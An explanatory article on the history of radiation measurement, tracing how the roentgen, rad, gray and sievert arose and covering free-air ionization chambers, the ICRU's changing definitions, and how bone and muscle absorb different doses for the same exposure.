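# From Roentgen to Sievert: How Radiation Measurement Moved from Exposure to Absorbed and Equivalent Dose

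## What do the roentgen, the gray and the sievert each measure?

Ionizing radiation, such as X-rays, gamma rays, alpha and beta particles, and neutrons, has enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms. Exposure, in roentgens, is a measure of how much X-ray or gamma radiation reaches a place, based on the ions it makes in air. Absorbed dose, in grays, is the energy that radiation leaves in each kilogram of a material. The sievert is the unit for a family of weighted doses, which are used to estimate harm and are calculated by multiplying absorbed dose by a factor for biological harm. Between 1928 and 1990, the experts who write radiation safety rules moved from roentgens to sieverts, but all three units are still used. An old survey meter may read in roentgens, hospitals prescribe radiotherapy in grays, and nuclear workers' dose records are in sieverts.

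The International Commission on Radiation Units and Measurements (ICRU), which grew out of a 1925 congress of radiologists, defines the quantities and units used to measure radiation. According to its *Fundamental Quantities and Units for Ionizing Radiation* (2011), the ICRU established the roentgen in 1928, absorbed dose in 1950 and the rad, the older unit of absorbed dose, in 1953. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends maximum radiation doses for workers and the public. It is a charity with no legal power, but virtually all national radiation regulations are based on its recommendations. The current general recommendations date from 2007.

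In 1928 the ICRP's forerunner could restrict only the hours that medical staff worked with radiation, because nobody yet had a system for measuring dose in which to express a limit. The ICRP now estimates that staff working those hours could receive about 1,000 millisieverts a year, twenty times the limit it set for workers in 1956.

### From a photon to an illness

An X-ray photon, a packet of electromagnetic energy, has no electric charge and ionizes almost nothing by itself. It may pass through a patient's chest without striking an atom. If it strikes one, it either gives up all its energy and vanishes or bounces away with less. In both cases it knocks out a fast electron, which does nearly all of the ionizing. The ICRU therefore calls photons and neutrons "indirectly ionizing" and charged particles "directly ionizing".

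Suppose the electron starts with 50 kiloelectronvolts (keV). An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt. Making one pair of ions in air takes about 34 electronvolts on average, so the electron would make roughly 1,500 pairs before it stopped. In tissue, it would travel about 0.04 millimeters.

The ionizations happen within picoseconds and are unevenly spread. *FLASH radiotherapy* (Herskind, O'Neill and Horsman, 2026) describes the track of a fast electron as small clusters of two to five ion pairs, about 500 nanometers apart. As the electron slows, the clusters crowd together, and it deposits its last keV or so within 10 to 30 nanometers. About a third of the dose from high-energy X-ray beams is deposited in track ends like this, and the review attributes most of the lasting biological damage to them.

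Radiation harms cells mostly by damaging their DNA. Some ionizations occur in the DNA itself. More often, an electron freed by the radiation breaks up a nearby water molecule and leaves a hydroxyl radical, which reacts with almost anything next to it. The radical lasts only a few nanoseconds, so it has to form within about two nanometers of the DNA to damage it. For X-rays, radiobiologists usually attribute two to three times as much cell killing to this indirect route as to direct hits.

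One gray of X-rays causes about 1,000 single-strand breaks in the DNA of each cell nucleus and about 40 double-strand breaks, in which both strands break at nearly the same spot. Cells repair the single-strand breaks efficiently and rejoin more than 98 percent of the double-strand breaks. According to Herskind and colleagues, an average of 0.3 to 0.5 lethal lesions per cell remain. If lethal lesions are distributed randomly among cells with an average of m per cell, the fraction of cells with none is e⁻ᵐ, so about 60 to 74 percent of cells survive a dose of one gray.

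Whether and how the patient falls ill depends on what the radiation did to the cells. If it kills enough of them, the tissue stops working properly, causing a tissue reaction such as a skin burn. Tissue reactions occur only above a threshold dose, because an organ can lose some cells without noticeable effect, and they get worse as the dose rises. The ICRP judges that no tissue suffers a clinically relevant loss of function at doses up to about 100 milligrays. According to the Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation protection, more than a few grays to the skin can redden it, and if a large population received 5 grays all at once, about half would die within 60 days.

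A cell that survives with altered DNA may give rise to a cancer years later. A larger dose makes the cancer more likely but not more severe, and radiation scientists call this kind of harm a stochastic effect, meaning one that occurs by chance. They also count heritable disease in the children of irradiated parents as stochastic. Nobody has found direct evidence of it in humans, but the ICRP includes it as a precaution because radiation causes it in laboratory animals.

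At low doses the ICRP assumes that the probability of a stochastic effect rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level, at an overall risk of death of about 5 percent per sievert. The commission doubts that biology or epidemiology will ever unambiguously verify this assumption at these doses. In a 2005 report, the French Academies argued for a practical threshold instead.

### Where each quantity sits

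Exposure belongs at the start of this chain. It describes the photons at a point in space by what they would do to air there, whether or not a person is present. As a formula,

X = ΔQ/Δm

where Δm is a small mass of air and ΔQ is the total charge of the ions of one sign that appear once every electron that the photons free in that mass has come to rest in air. (Counting both signs would give zero.) One roentgen is 2.58 × 10⁻⁴ coulomb per kilogram. The awkward number preserves the size of an earlier definition in other units.

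The definition covers only photons in air. A neutron beam has no exposure, however dangerous it is, and a worker who breathes in dust that emits alpha particles may have an exposure of almost zero roentgens. (In everyday use, "exposure" has the wider meaning of being near radiation.) Even for photons, according to the ICRU's *Radiation Quantities and Units* (1962), physicists could not easily measure exposure above a few million electronvolts or below a few thousand.

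One step further along is kerma, a name built from "kinetic energy released in material". It is the starting kinetic energy of all the charged particles that photons or neutrons set free in a small mass of a stated material, divided by that mass:

K = ΔE_K/Δm

Kerma is measured in grays, like absorbed dose, and the two often have nearly the same value. They differ when the freed electrons carry energy out of the small mass before they stop, or radiate some of it as new X-rays.

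Absorbed dose counts only the energy that stays:

D = ΔE/Δm

Absorbed dose is the energy ΔE that radiation imparts to a mass Δm, divided by that mass. The energy imparted is essentially the radiation energy that enters the mass minus the energy that leaves it. One gray is one joule per kilogram. The older unit, the rad, is 100 ergs per gram, or 0.01 gray. The definition applies to every kind of ionizing radiation and every material, so a dose in grays needs to specify the material, such as air, water, bone or muscle.

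No single number converts roentgens to grays, because different materials absorb different amounts of energy from the same photons. Producing one coulomb of ions in air takes about 34 joules, so one roentgen (2.58 × 10⁻⁴ coulombs per kilogram) corresponds to a dose of about 0.0088 gray in air. In soft tissue, one roentgen of the medium-energy X-rays that hospitals used when the ICRU introduced the rad gives close to one rad, a convenient coincidence that does not always hold.

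The weighted doses come at the end of the chain, where the concern is harm:

weighted dose = D × factor

The sievert measures absorbed dose multiplied by a factor for the type of radiation. The ICRP's current factor is 1 for photons and electrons, 2 for protons and 20 for alpha particles, while for neutrons it varies with their energy. Older documents use the rem instead of the sievert. Because the factor is a pure number, a sievert, like a gray, is a joule per kilogram, and only the separate name shows that the absorbed dose has been multiplied by the factor. Several quantities measured in these units have confusingly similar names. Dose equivalent dates from 1962 and equivalent dose from 1990, while effective dose also weights each organ for its share of the total risk.

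The gray is the unit of absorbed dose, which the ICRP regards as a rigorous physical quantity and for which laboratories keep primary standards. The sievert is the unit of equivalent dose, which nobody can measure directly in the body. The weighting factors that convert absorbed dose to equivalent dose are, according to the ICRP, a matter of judgment based on a broad range of experiments.

| Quantity | What it describes | Old unit | SI unit | Conversion |
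|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Charge of the ions that photons make in air, per mass of air | roentgen (R) | coulomb per kilogram (C/kg) | 1 R = 2.58 × 10⁻⁴ C/kg |
| Absorbed dose | Energy left in a material, per mass of that material | rad | gray (Gy) | 1 Gy = 100 rad |
| Weighted doses | Absorbed dose times a factor for expected harm | rem | sievert (Sv) | 1 Sv = 100 rem |

### One gray of X-rays and one gray of alpha particles

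A dose of 5 grays kills about half the people who receive it. That is 5 joules per kilogram, only enough to warm the body by about a thousandth of a degree Celsius. The damage must therefore come from how densely the radiation deposits energy along each track, rather than from the total energy.

Linear energy transfer, or LET, is the energy that a charged particle leaves per unit length of its path, usually given in keV per micrometer (a thousandth of a millimeter). The electrons that cobalt-60 gamma rays set moving have an LET of about 0.3, according to *Review of Radiation Oncology Physics*, a teaching handbook, and those from 250-kilovolt X-rays about 2. An alpha particle is a helium nucleus, some 7,000 times heavier than an electron and with twice the charge, and it moves through tissue slowly. *Tracking Down Alpha-Particles* gives its LET as 70 to 90 at the start of the track and about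 237 near the end. The track ends within 37 to 77 micrometers, a few cells' width. From outside the body, alpha particles barely get through the dead outer layer of the skin. They become dangerous when a person inhales or swallows the source, as with radon gas.

One gray deposits about 6.2 keV per cubic micrometer of tissue, so a round cell nucleus 8 micrometers across receives about 1,700 keV whichever radiation delivers the dose. A straight track through a sphere that size averages a little over 5 micrometers in length. An electron that deposits 0.3 keV per micrometer leaves about 1.6 keV as it crosses the nucleus, so one gray takes about 1,000 electrons. An alpha particle that deposits 100 keV per micrometer leaves more than 500 keV, so about three are enough. *Cellular Pathways in Response to Ionizing Radiation* gives similar estimates of about a thousand electron tracks per nucleus,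 or three or four dense tracks.

Equal absorbed doses of alpha particles and X-rays do different amounts of damage. *Comparison of High- and Low-LET Radiation-Induced DNA Double-Strand Break Processing* used a microscope to track a tagged repair protein that gathers at double-strand breaks in the DNA of living cells. X-rays produced many separate spots of the protein, which cleared quickly. Alpha particles produced fewer, brighter spots that lasted longer, and a single spot often contained several sites where the cell was trimming broken DNA ends. The paper concludes that alpha particles make double-strand breaks very close together. It suggests that this clustering, along with the disturbed repair, may be why alpha radiation kills more cells than a similar dose of X-rays.

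According to *Importance of Engaging in Dialogue with the Population After a Nuclear Accident*, a low absorbed dose of 10 milligrays corresponds to about ten electron tracks through every nucleus, but only one alpha track for every 25 nuclei. With alpha radiation, 24 of every 25 cells receive nothing and the other receives about 250 milligrays. The absorbed dose is 10 milligrays in both cases because it is an average over a mass large enough to contain many tracks. The ICRU pointed out in 1962 that such an average may not be enough to interpret radiation's effects when the fluctuations around it are large.

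Biologists express the difference in harm as relative biological effectiveness (RBE), which is the dose of a reference radiation, usually X-rays or gamma rays, divided by the dose of the other radiation that has the same effect. RBE depends on the effect chosen, the dose and the dose rate. The factor of 20 for alpha particles draws on RBE values for stochastic effects at low doses. With this factor, one milligray of alpha particles to an organ counts as 20 millisieverts, while one milligray of X-rays counts as 1.

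The sievert is the wrong unit for judging injury at a dose as high as one gray. The RBE of alpha particles is generally lower for tissue reactions than for cancer, and the ICRP advises against using equivalent or effective dose to decide whether someone needs treatment for tissue reactions. Doctors should work in grays, with an RBE suited to the injury. One gray of alpha radiation harms an organ more than one gray of X-rays, but it should not be expected to do as much damage as twenty grays of X-rays.

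## Why did the first international unit count ions in air?

When radiologists held their first international congress, in London in 1925, they had no agreed unit for X-ray or radium treatment. In *History of the International Commission on Radiological Units and Measurements (ICRU)*, the physicist Lauriston Taylor (1958) gives this as the main reason for founding the ICRU. Doctors had been judging doses by how much the skin reddened, how much a chemical pastille changed color or how dark photographic film became.

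Some laboratories already measured X-rays by the ions they made in air, as the French physicist Paul Villard had proposed in 1908. But by the mid-1920s two rival units shared the name roentgen and the symbol R. Hermann Behnken, of Germany's national standards laboratory in Berlin, based his on the charge released in a cubic centimeter of air. The Paris physicist Iser Solomon based his on radium. He defined one unit as the amount of X-rays that ionized the air in a small graphite chamber as much as a gram of radium two centimeters away. In 1926 a committee of the Radiological Society of North America put the German unit at 2.25 times the French one, in a report reprinted in the US National Bureau of Standards' *X-Ray Measurements and Protection 1913-1964* (1981). A German clinic that copied a French treatment of 1,000 R would have given more than twice the intended dose. Converting by that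 ratio did not solve the problem, because the ratio changed with the wavelength of the X-rays.

The committee favored ionization in air because it found that the older methods lacked uniformity and accuracy, especially for comparing X-rays of different wavelengths. Much of the problem came from the materials those methods used. At the lower energies that hospitals used, the chance that a gram of material absorbs a photon outright rises roughly as the cube of its atomic number, the number of protons in each nucleus. Photographic film contains silver (atomic number 47), and the pastilles contained barium (56) and platinum (78), so they absorbed soft X-rays far more strongly than flesh does, by a factor that varied with energy.

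Air is mostly nitrogen (atomic number 7) and oxygen (8). Its effective atomic number, an average weighted for photoelectric absorption, is about 7.6, and muscle's is about 7.4. At higher energies, photons mostly scatter off electrons instead, and air and muscle have nearly the same number of electrons per gram. A beam therefore gives the two materials similar amounts of energy per gram, so equal numbers of roentgens had roughly equal effects on soft tissue. But the committee warned that the number of units needed to redden skin still depended on how penetrating the rays were.

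Air was also convenient, since every laboratory has it, its composition hardly varies, and an electrical instrument can register the ions at once. In 1962 the ICRU was urging radiologists to use absorbed dose more widely, but it still considered exposure convenient to keep for X-rays and gamma rays.

### The 1928 definition

In Stockholm in 1928, the ICRU adopted a definition very close to Behnken's. One roentgen, then written r, was the quantity of X-rays that produced one electrostatic unit of charge in one cubic centimeter of air at 0 °C and a pressure of 76 centimeters of mercury. The secondary electrons had to be "fully utilized", the chamber had to be free of any "wall effect", and the charge had to be measured "at saturation current".

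The electrostatic unit of charge equals 3.34 × 10⁻¹⁰ coulomb, or the charge of about two billion ions. At the specified temperature and pressure, a cubic centimeter of air has a mass of 1.293 milligrams. Dividing the charge by this mass gives the modern figure for the roentgen, 2.58 × 10⁻⁴ coulomb per kilogram. Behnken had specified 18 °C, at which air is less dense, so his unit was nearly 7 percent larger.

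Secondary electrons are the fast electrons that photons set free. One that starts with 50 keV travels about 4 centimeters in air, so it makes most of its ions outside the cubic centimeter where it started. To use the electrons fully, a physicist has to count those ions too.

The wall effect arises when X-rays strike the side of the chamber and knock electrons out of the wall as well as the air. The reading then depends on what the wall is made of. A wall too close to the beam also stops electrons before they have finished ionizing the air.

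Positive and negative ions attract each other and recombine unless an electric field pulls them apart. As the voltage across the chamber rises, more ions reach the plates and the current grows. Once nearly all of them arrive, the current levels off at a steady value called the saturation current.

At its next meeting, in Paris in 1931, the ICRU repeated the definition almost word for word. It settled on the spelling "roentgen" and added that the intensity of a beam should be given in roentgens per second. Safety committees soon set their first limits in roentgens per day.

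### The free-air chamber

The free-air ionization chamber puts this definition into practice. It avoids the wall effect by surrounding the air under test with more air.

An X-ray beam enters a lead-shielded box through a round hole, about a centimeter across, in a disk of lead, gold or tungsten alloy. The beam passes between two metal plates without touching either. A high voltage on one plate drives ions of one sign to the other, where only a central strip, the collector, feeds the meter. Guard plates on both sides of the collector are held at its voltage. Fine wires around the gap, at voltages that step evenly from one plate to the other, help keep the electric field straight. With a straight field, the collector gathers ions from a slab of air exactly as long as itself.

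Some electrons from this slab fly forward out of it and make ions that the collector misses. Electrons from the air next to the slab fly in and make ions that the collector gathers. If there is enough air in front of and behind the slab, and the beam barely weakens across it, the gains equal the losses. Physicists call this balance electronic equilibrium. It does not compensate for electrons that fly sideways, so the plates have to be far enough apart for those electrons to stop in air.

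The remaining step is to find the mass of air in which the electrons started. Its volume is the area of the hole, A, times the length of the collector, L. (Beyond the hole the beam spreads out, but it weakens in the same proportion, so the area of the hole is the right one to use.) If Q is the charge collected and ρ is the density of the air, the exposure at the hole is

X = Q/(ρAL)

If the hole is 1 centimeter across and the collector is 10 centimeters long, the volume is 7.9 cubic centimeters. At 0 °C and standard pressure, one roentgen then releases 7.9 electrostatic units, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ coulomb, and a beam of 50 roentgens a minute produces a current of about two billionths of an ampere. Taylor ran the X-ray program at the National Bureau of Standards from 1927. To measure such small currents, he fed in an opposing charge from a capacitor of known capacitance until an electrometer read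 zero.

According to the National Bureau of Standards' 1957 handbook *Design of Free-Air Ionization Chambers*, physicists must make small corrections to the result for humidity, for X-rays that air absorbs between the hole and the collector, and for extra ions from X-rays that scatter in the chamber. These ions add 0.2 to 0.3 percent within 10 centimeters of the beam.

This procedure requires measurements of length, temperature, pressure and electric charge, which a national standards laboratory could already make well, and it does not depend on a particular object. Radium measurements, by contrast, relied on an international standard prepared by Marie Curie, about 22 milligrams of radium chloride kept in a glass tube outside Paris.

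Free-air chambers were too bulky for everyday hospital work, so hospitals used thimble chambers, which were small enough to place on a patient. In 1924 Hugo Fricke and Otto Glasser built one from materials with the same effective atomic number as air, so that its walls would release electrons much as air does. A standards laboratory could measure a beam with its free-air chamber, then calibrate a thimble chamber by placing it where the free-air chamber's aperture had been. A few hospitals built free-air chambers of their own. ORAU's *Herb Parker's Free Air Ionization Chamber for X-Ray Measurements* shows one that the physicist Herbert Parker made in Seattle around 1937, and notes that free-air chambers appear in every textbook but are rarely seen in practice.

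### Did the national standards agree?

A laboratory could follow the definition and still build an inaccurate chamber. William Duane's chamber at Harvard read 10 to 15 percent low. Behnken's early chamber in Berlin held air at up to six atmospheres, which shortened the electrons' paths, but it read as much as 15 percent low because many ions recombined before the field could separate them. When Taylor arrived at the Bureau, his predecessor gave him a chamber of Duane's type, a brass box 8 inches square and 3 inches thick, to use as the standard. Taylor's rough tests showed that the value it gave was uncertain by 25 percent because the plates were too close to each other and to the grounded box.

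Behnken made the first international comparison of standards with a portable thimble chamber. Taylor dates it to 1928, although his later history for the National Bureau of Standards places Behnken's American visit in late 1927. Behnken hoped to check his measurements against the Bureau's, but the Bureau did not yet have a suitable standard. A thimble chamber was also an unreliable way to compare laboratories' standards, since its calibration might shift unnoticed in transit.

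In 1931, Taylor took a free-air chamber to Europe. Guard wires let him put the lead shielding within an inch or so of the plates, which made the chamber light enough to move with one hand.

At the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, England, the British and American chambers agreed closely on the first day. The next day, Taylor and his British colleagues compared the two systems part by part and found several mismatches, so the agreement had been partly luck. The biggest discrepancy was in the area of the hole in the British chamber, which was simply drilled in lead. After corrections, the standards agreed to about 1 percent. In Berlin, where Behnken had replaced his pressurized chamber with a large cylindrical one, the difference was just over 0.5 percent at tube voltages up to 180 kilovolts. Taylor thought neither standard was accurate to much better than 1 percent.

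In Paris, a free-air chamber and Solomon's radium-based thimble chamber gave readings that differed by a factor of about 2.2. Solomon then accepted the free-air chamber as his fundamental standard, and the Bureau later built him a copy of Taylor's chamber.

The British and American chambers agreed, but in 1953 L. A. W. Kemp, working in England, concluded that both should read a few percent low at the higher energies because of their dimensions. The Bureau built a larger chamber and found that its working standard was about 2 percent low. By 1957 the larger national laboratories had compared their chambers again, and after corrections the differences were about 0.5 percent.

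### The 1937 redefinition

By the mid-1930s, physicists could make X-rays with a million volts, and radiologists also wanted to measure the gamma rays from radium in roentgens. Some of the electrons this radiation frees travel several meters in air. Taylor estimated that a free-air chamber for these energies would need to be a cube about 12 feet on each side.

An ambiguity in the definition also mattered at high energies. In a 1936 note, Taylor pointed out that the definition referred to the ions produced in a cubic centimeter of air, while the standard chambers measured all the ions produced by electrons that started in a known volume, wherever those ions formed. The two numbers are the same at low voltages but differ in a narrow high-energy beam, because many of the electrons leave the beam and ionize the air around it. Taylor wanted the definition to describe what laboratories were measuring.

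The ICRU considered new wording for the definition of the roentgen in Zurich in 1934. Germany, France, Sweden and Italy accepted an American proposal, but the British physicist E. A. Owen attacked it and the old wording stayed. The ICRU changed the definition in Chicago in 1937. A roentgen became the quantity of X-rays or gamma rays whose "associated corpuscular emission per 0.001293 g of air" produces, in air, ions carrying one electrostatic unit of charge of either sign. The corpuscular emission consists of the electrons that the photons set free.

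The new definition's 0.001293 grams is the mass of the cubic centimeter of air in the old one, so the unit stayed the same size. But the new definition does not include a chamber, its walls or its saturation current. Taylor described the earlier wording as "in reality, more a definition of a device than a physical quantity". Physicists could now use any method that gave the charge per mass of air, such as compressing the air to shorten the electrons' paths, or measuring the ions in a small cavity inside graphite, which supplies electrons much as the surrounding air would.

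Gamma-ray results still varied more than X-ray results had in 1931. In 1938, five laboratories reported the exposure rate one centimeter from a milligram of radium, and their values ranged from 7.9 to 8.6 roentgens an hour, a spread of about 9 percent. The Bureau measured 8.16 using a chamber of compressed air.

The 1937 text also caused new confusion by calling the roentgen a unit of "quantity or dose". The roentgen measures neither the total energy of the radiation passing through a place nor what a patient absorbs, and Taylor wrote that the confusion troubled the ICRU for many years. In letters that autumn, Charles Lauritsen, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, suggested two units, the duane for the radiation and the roentgen for the dose. Taylor liked the idea but doubted that Europeans would accept the name, since Germans had been first to define the roentgen. The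 Canadian physicist George Laurence objected that most radiologists did not clearly understand the roentgen they already had, and that a harder unit would undo the progress made in teaching them. War then intervened, and the ICRU did not meet again until 1950.

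## Why did equal readings in roentgens not mean equal doses?

Two tissues that receive equal exposures can absorb very different amounts of energy, depending on what they contain and on the energy of the photons. When the ICRU adopted the rad in 1953, hospitals lacked the data to convert roentgens to rads. The ICRU (1957) supplied the data in the report of its 1956 meetings and also described the roentgen's limits.

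### From roentgens to rads

The conversion starts with air. One roentgen, or one electrostatic unit of charge in 0.001293 grams of air, comes to 1.61 × 10¹² ion pairs per gram. The ICRU took 34 electronvolts as the average energy an electron spends on each pair, and one electronvolt is 1.602 × 10⁻¹² erg, so the energy that one roentgen leaves in air is

1.61 × 10¹² × 34 × 1.602 × 10⁻¹² = 87.7 ergs per gram

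One roentgen gives air a dose of 0.877 rad, if producing an ion pair takes 34 electronvolts. This holds for all photons above about 20 keV, because the energy per ion pair hardly changes in that range. The value of 34 was uncertain by about one electronvolt either way. In *Physical Aspects of Irradiation* (1962), the ICRU lowered it to 33.7, which gives 0.869 rad. Physicists now use 33.97, which gives 0.876 rad.

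For any other material, the calculation needs the mass energy-absorption coefficient, written μ/ρ here. This is the fraction of a beam's energy that a thin layer of the material absorbs, divided by the layer's mass per square centimeter. Two materials at the same point in the same beam meet the same photons, so their doses are in the ratio of their coefficients. If R is the exposure in roentgens, the dose D in rads is

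D = 0.877 × R × (μ/ρ of the material) ÷ (μ/ρ of air)

Physicists write D = fR, where D is the absorbed dose, R is the exposure in roentgens, and the f-factor, f, combines everything else in the conversion. Equal readings in roentgens mean equal doses only if f is the same in both cases.

The absorbed dose per roentgen, f, is nearly constant for muscle but varies widely with photon energy for bone. In the ICRU's 1956 tables, f for muscle stays between 0.92 and 0.97 rad per roentgen from 20 keV to 3 MeV, while f for bone is 4.43 at 30 keV and 0.93 at 1 MeV.

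### Why bone absorbs more

Bone contains calcium (atomic number 20) and phosphorus (15), while muscle is almost entirely hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. Absorption at low energies rises steeply with atomic number, so a gram of calcium absorbs 23 times as much energy as a gram of oxygen at 30 keV. The ICRU assumed bone was 14.7 percent calcium and 7.0 percent phosphorus by weight. On its figures, those two elements account for about 88 percent of the energy bone absorbs at 30 keV.

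At higher energies, absorption depends instead on the number of electrons per gram. Hydrogen has about twice as many as other light elements, and bone contains less hydrogen than muscle. Bone therefore absorbs slightly less per gram than muscle from about 300 keV up to 3 MeV.

At low energies, the size of the difference depends on the composition assumed for bone. The ICRU's sources gave calcium contents of about 14.5 percent for the femur and 20.2 percent for the skull, and one gave only 11 percent for long bones and ribs. The ICRP's reference composition for cortical bone, the dense outer part, has 21.0 percent calcium and 10.5 percent phosphorus, according to the Particle Data Group's *Atomic and nuclear properties of cortical bone (ICRP)*. With that composition, the ICRU's 1956 coefficients give an f of about 6 at 30 keV instead of 4.43.

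An X-ray tube emits photons with a wide range of energies, up to a maximum set by its voltage. With moderate filtering, the average energy is about 40 to 45 percent of the maximum. The table gives the ICRU's 1956 values of f for typical beams, with cobalt-60 gamma rays for comparison.

| Radiation | f in muscle (rad per roentgen) | f in bone (rad per roentgen) | Bone dose ÷ muscle dose |
|---|---|---|---|
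| 100 kV X-rays | 0.94 | 3.10 | 3.3 |
| 150 kV X-rays | 0.94 | 2.69 | 2.9 |
| 200 kV X-rays | 0.95 | 2.05 | 2.2 |
| 250 kV X-rays | 0.95 | 1.76 | 1.9 |
| 400 kV X-rays | 0.97 | 1.11 | 1.1 |
| Cobalt-60 gamma rays | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.0 |

Beams of the same voltage can also give bone different doses for the same reading in roentgens. Physicists describe how penetrating a beam is by its half-value layer, the thickness of metal that halves its strength. The 250 kV beam in the table has a half-value layer of 1 millimeter of copper. A heavier filter that raises this to 2 millimeters lowers f in bone from 1.76 to 1.42. If two hospitals each gave 1,000 roentgens at 250 kV, one using the lighter filter and the other the heavier, the bone dose would be about a quarter higher with the lighter filter.

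### The ICRU's example

In the ICRU's worked example, a radiologist treats a patient with the 250 kV beam from the table, through a field of 100 square centimeters. Without the patient, the exposure at the position of the skin is 1,000 roentgens. With the patient in place, photons scatter back out of the body and raise the exposure by a factor of 1.36, to 1,360 roentgens. At 0.95 rad per roentgen, the dose to soft tissue at the surface is 1,292 rad.

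Deeper in the body the beam is weaker. At the depth where soft tissue receives 80 percent of its surface dose, the exposure is about 0.80 × 1,360, or 1,088 roentgens. The doses there are

soft tissue: 1,088 × 0.95 = 1,034 rad

bone: 1,088 × 1.76 = 1,915 rad

The exposure is the same in both cases, but the bone absorbs 85 percent more.

Soft tissue that touches bone also receives about 1,915 rad, because electrons from the bone cross into it. A 250 keV electron travels about 0.7 millimeters in tissue. Beyond that distance from the bone, the dose is the ordinary soft-tissue value.

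The table's values are for the beam as it leaves the machine. Inside the body, scattering lowers the average photon energy, which raises f in bone. For a 400 kV beam with a large field, the ICRU gave f in bone as 1.39 at a depth of 10 centimeters in water, compared with 1.11 for the original beam. In muscle, f differed by less than 0.5 percent.

### Do bone cells receive the bone dose?

The ICRU's report notes that bone can absorb more than three times as much as the soft tissue beside it. A footnote adds that experiments had given smaller ratios, citing work by Woodard and Spiers in 1953, and suggests that the composition of bone may vary sharply over small distances. Living cells in bone sit in small spaces within the mineral. At the low energies where bone absorbs the most per roentgen, electrons travel only a few hundredths of a millimeter, so many that start in the mineral stop before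 they reach the cells. The average dose to bone would therefore be higher than the dose to its cells.

The dose to bone marrow depends heavily on geometry. Belley, Ashcraft and colleagues (2015), in *Microdosimetric and Biological Effects of Photon Irradiation at Different Energies in Bone Marrow*, simulated the dose to marrow in mouse vertebrae and femurs, using models built from scans with a resolution of 5 micrometers. With 320 kV X-rays and a half-value layer of 1 millimeter of copper, the marrow's average dose was 1.17 times that of soft tissue. A heavier filter reduced this to 1.08, and with cesium-137 gamma rays it was 1.01. The 17 percent excess is much smaller than the excess in the mineral itself, but it was enough for the less filtered X-rays to kill significantly more blood-forming cells, both in live mice that received 6 grays to soft tissue and among marrow cells on a bone-like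 surface.

This affects laboratories that are now replacing cesium-137 sources with X-ray machines, partly because someone could steal the cesium and spread it with a bomb. *Tumor response and tolerability under fractionated x-ray irradiation in a mouse xenograft* (2026) cites comparisons in which X-ray machines and cesium had similar biological effects, with some discrepancies that depended on the target's geometry and material. Belley and colleagues advise researchers who study blood formation to use the highest voltage and heaviest filter they can.

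Doctors also have to allow for bone. *Monte Carlo modeling of radiation dose from radiation therapy with superficial x‐rays* (2025) simulated the low-voltage beams used to treat skin. Bone 3 millimeters below the surface received a dose about 510 percent higher than water at the surface with a 100 kV beam, and about 410 percent higher with a 50 kV beam. According to *Treatment planning with a 2.5 MV photon beam for radiation therapy* (2022), conventional planning programs use a CT scan to find the density of each part of the body, but not its atomic number. They model scattering well but underestimate the dose to bone when a beam contains many low-energy photons.

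### Why the roentgen stopped at 3 MeV

The formula D = fR also assumes electronic equilibrium, the balance between incoming and outgoing electrons that free-air chambers rely on. Without it, the charge a small chamber collects differs from the charge that defines the roentgen.

According to the ICRU, equilibrium at a point requires the radiation to have the same intensity and mix of energies as far out as the fastest electrons can travel. The material also has to absorb photons and slow down electrons in the same way throughout that region. The second condition fails beside a bone and at the skin, where air meets tissue.

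With a cobalt-60 source close to the body, for example, the air in front of the skin supplies few electrons, and most of the electrons freed in the skin fly forward into deeper tissue. The exposure is highest at the surface, but the absorbed dose starts low and builds up over the first few millimeters. Multiplying the exposure at the skin by 0.96 would greatly overestimate the dose there.

The first condition fails everywhere at high energies. Photons of 3 MeV can free electrons that travel about 1.4 centimeters in water, and the beam loses about 5 percent of its photons over that distance. At 20 MeV the electrons can travel about 9 centimeters, and the beam loses about 15 percent. The electrons that cross a chamber therefore started nearer the source, where there were more photons. As a result, the chamber collects more charge than the photons at its position would produce, and the error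 grows with energy.

The ICRU therefore set 3 MeV as the practical upper limit for the roentgen. It called the choice arbitrary, since the error grows gradually and there is no particular energy at which the unit fails. Hospitals were beginning to use beams above 3 MeV, but the ICRU was not ready to make a firm recommendation for measuring them. It suggested measuring either the energy the beam carries through each square centimeter per second or the absorbed dose rate in a block of plastic, at the depth where the dose peaks.

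### Neutrons and charged particles

The roentgen applied only to photons, so it could not measure alpha and beta particles, which ionize directly, or neutrons. Neutrons free charged particles, as photons do, but air is a poor substitute for tissue in a neutron beam.

About 90 percent of the dose that fast neutrons give to tissue comes from protons they knock out of hydrogen atoms. A neutron loses half its energy on average when it hits a hydrogen nucleus, which has almost the same mass, but only about an eighth when it hits a nitrogen nucleus. Muscle is about 10 percent hydrogen by weight, and dry air contains essentially none. The ICRU's 1956 data imply that 1 MeV neutrons leave roughly ten times as much energy in a gram of muscle as in a gram of air. Air also contains much more nitrogen than tissue does, and nitrogen nuclei release protons when they absorb neutrons.

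Physicists built chambers with walls of hydrogen-rich plastic or gelatin to measure neutron doses, because they could not measure neutrons in air and apply a correction of a few percent, as they did to find X-ray doses in muscle. During the Second World War they also devised new units for neutron doses. The ICRU's 1956 definition of exposure left room to extend it to other kinds of radiation, but in 1962 the ICRU limited it to photons.

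### A unit without a quantity

In physics, a unit does not usually identify the quantity being measured. Heights and wavelengths, for example, can both be given in meters. The ICRU defined the roentgen as a unit in 1928 but did not properly define the quantity it was a unit of, and in 1962 it called this the most serious source of confusion in the field. The word "roentgen" had acquired a "double role", indicating both the size of a measurement and the kind of quantity measured.

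Even the energy in the beam could differ widely for the same number of roentgens. A beam of 100 keV photons has to carry about six times as much energy through each square centimeter as a beam of 30 keV photons to produce one roentgen, because air absorbs a much smaller fraction of the energy at 100 keV.

In 1950 the ICRU kept the phrase "quantity or dose" from its 1937 definition of the roentgen. By 1956 it wanted to call the quantity "exposure", to distinguish it from absorbed dose. Some ICRP members objected because laws and regulations already used the word "dose" for limits in roentgens. The two commissions settled on "exposure dose". The ICRU defined this as a measure of radiation based on its ability to ionize, and admitted that the wording was deliberately loose. A note gave a stricter definition, as charge per mass of air. The ICRU adopted the stricter definition in 1962, 34 years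 after the roentgen was introduced. It also shortened the name to "exposure", since most legal codes had by then changed to rads or rems.

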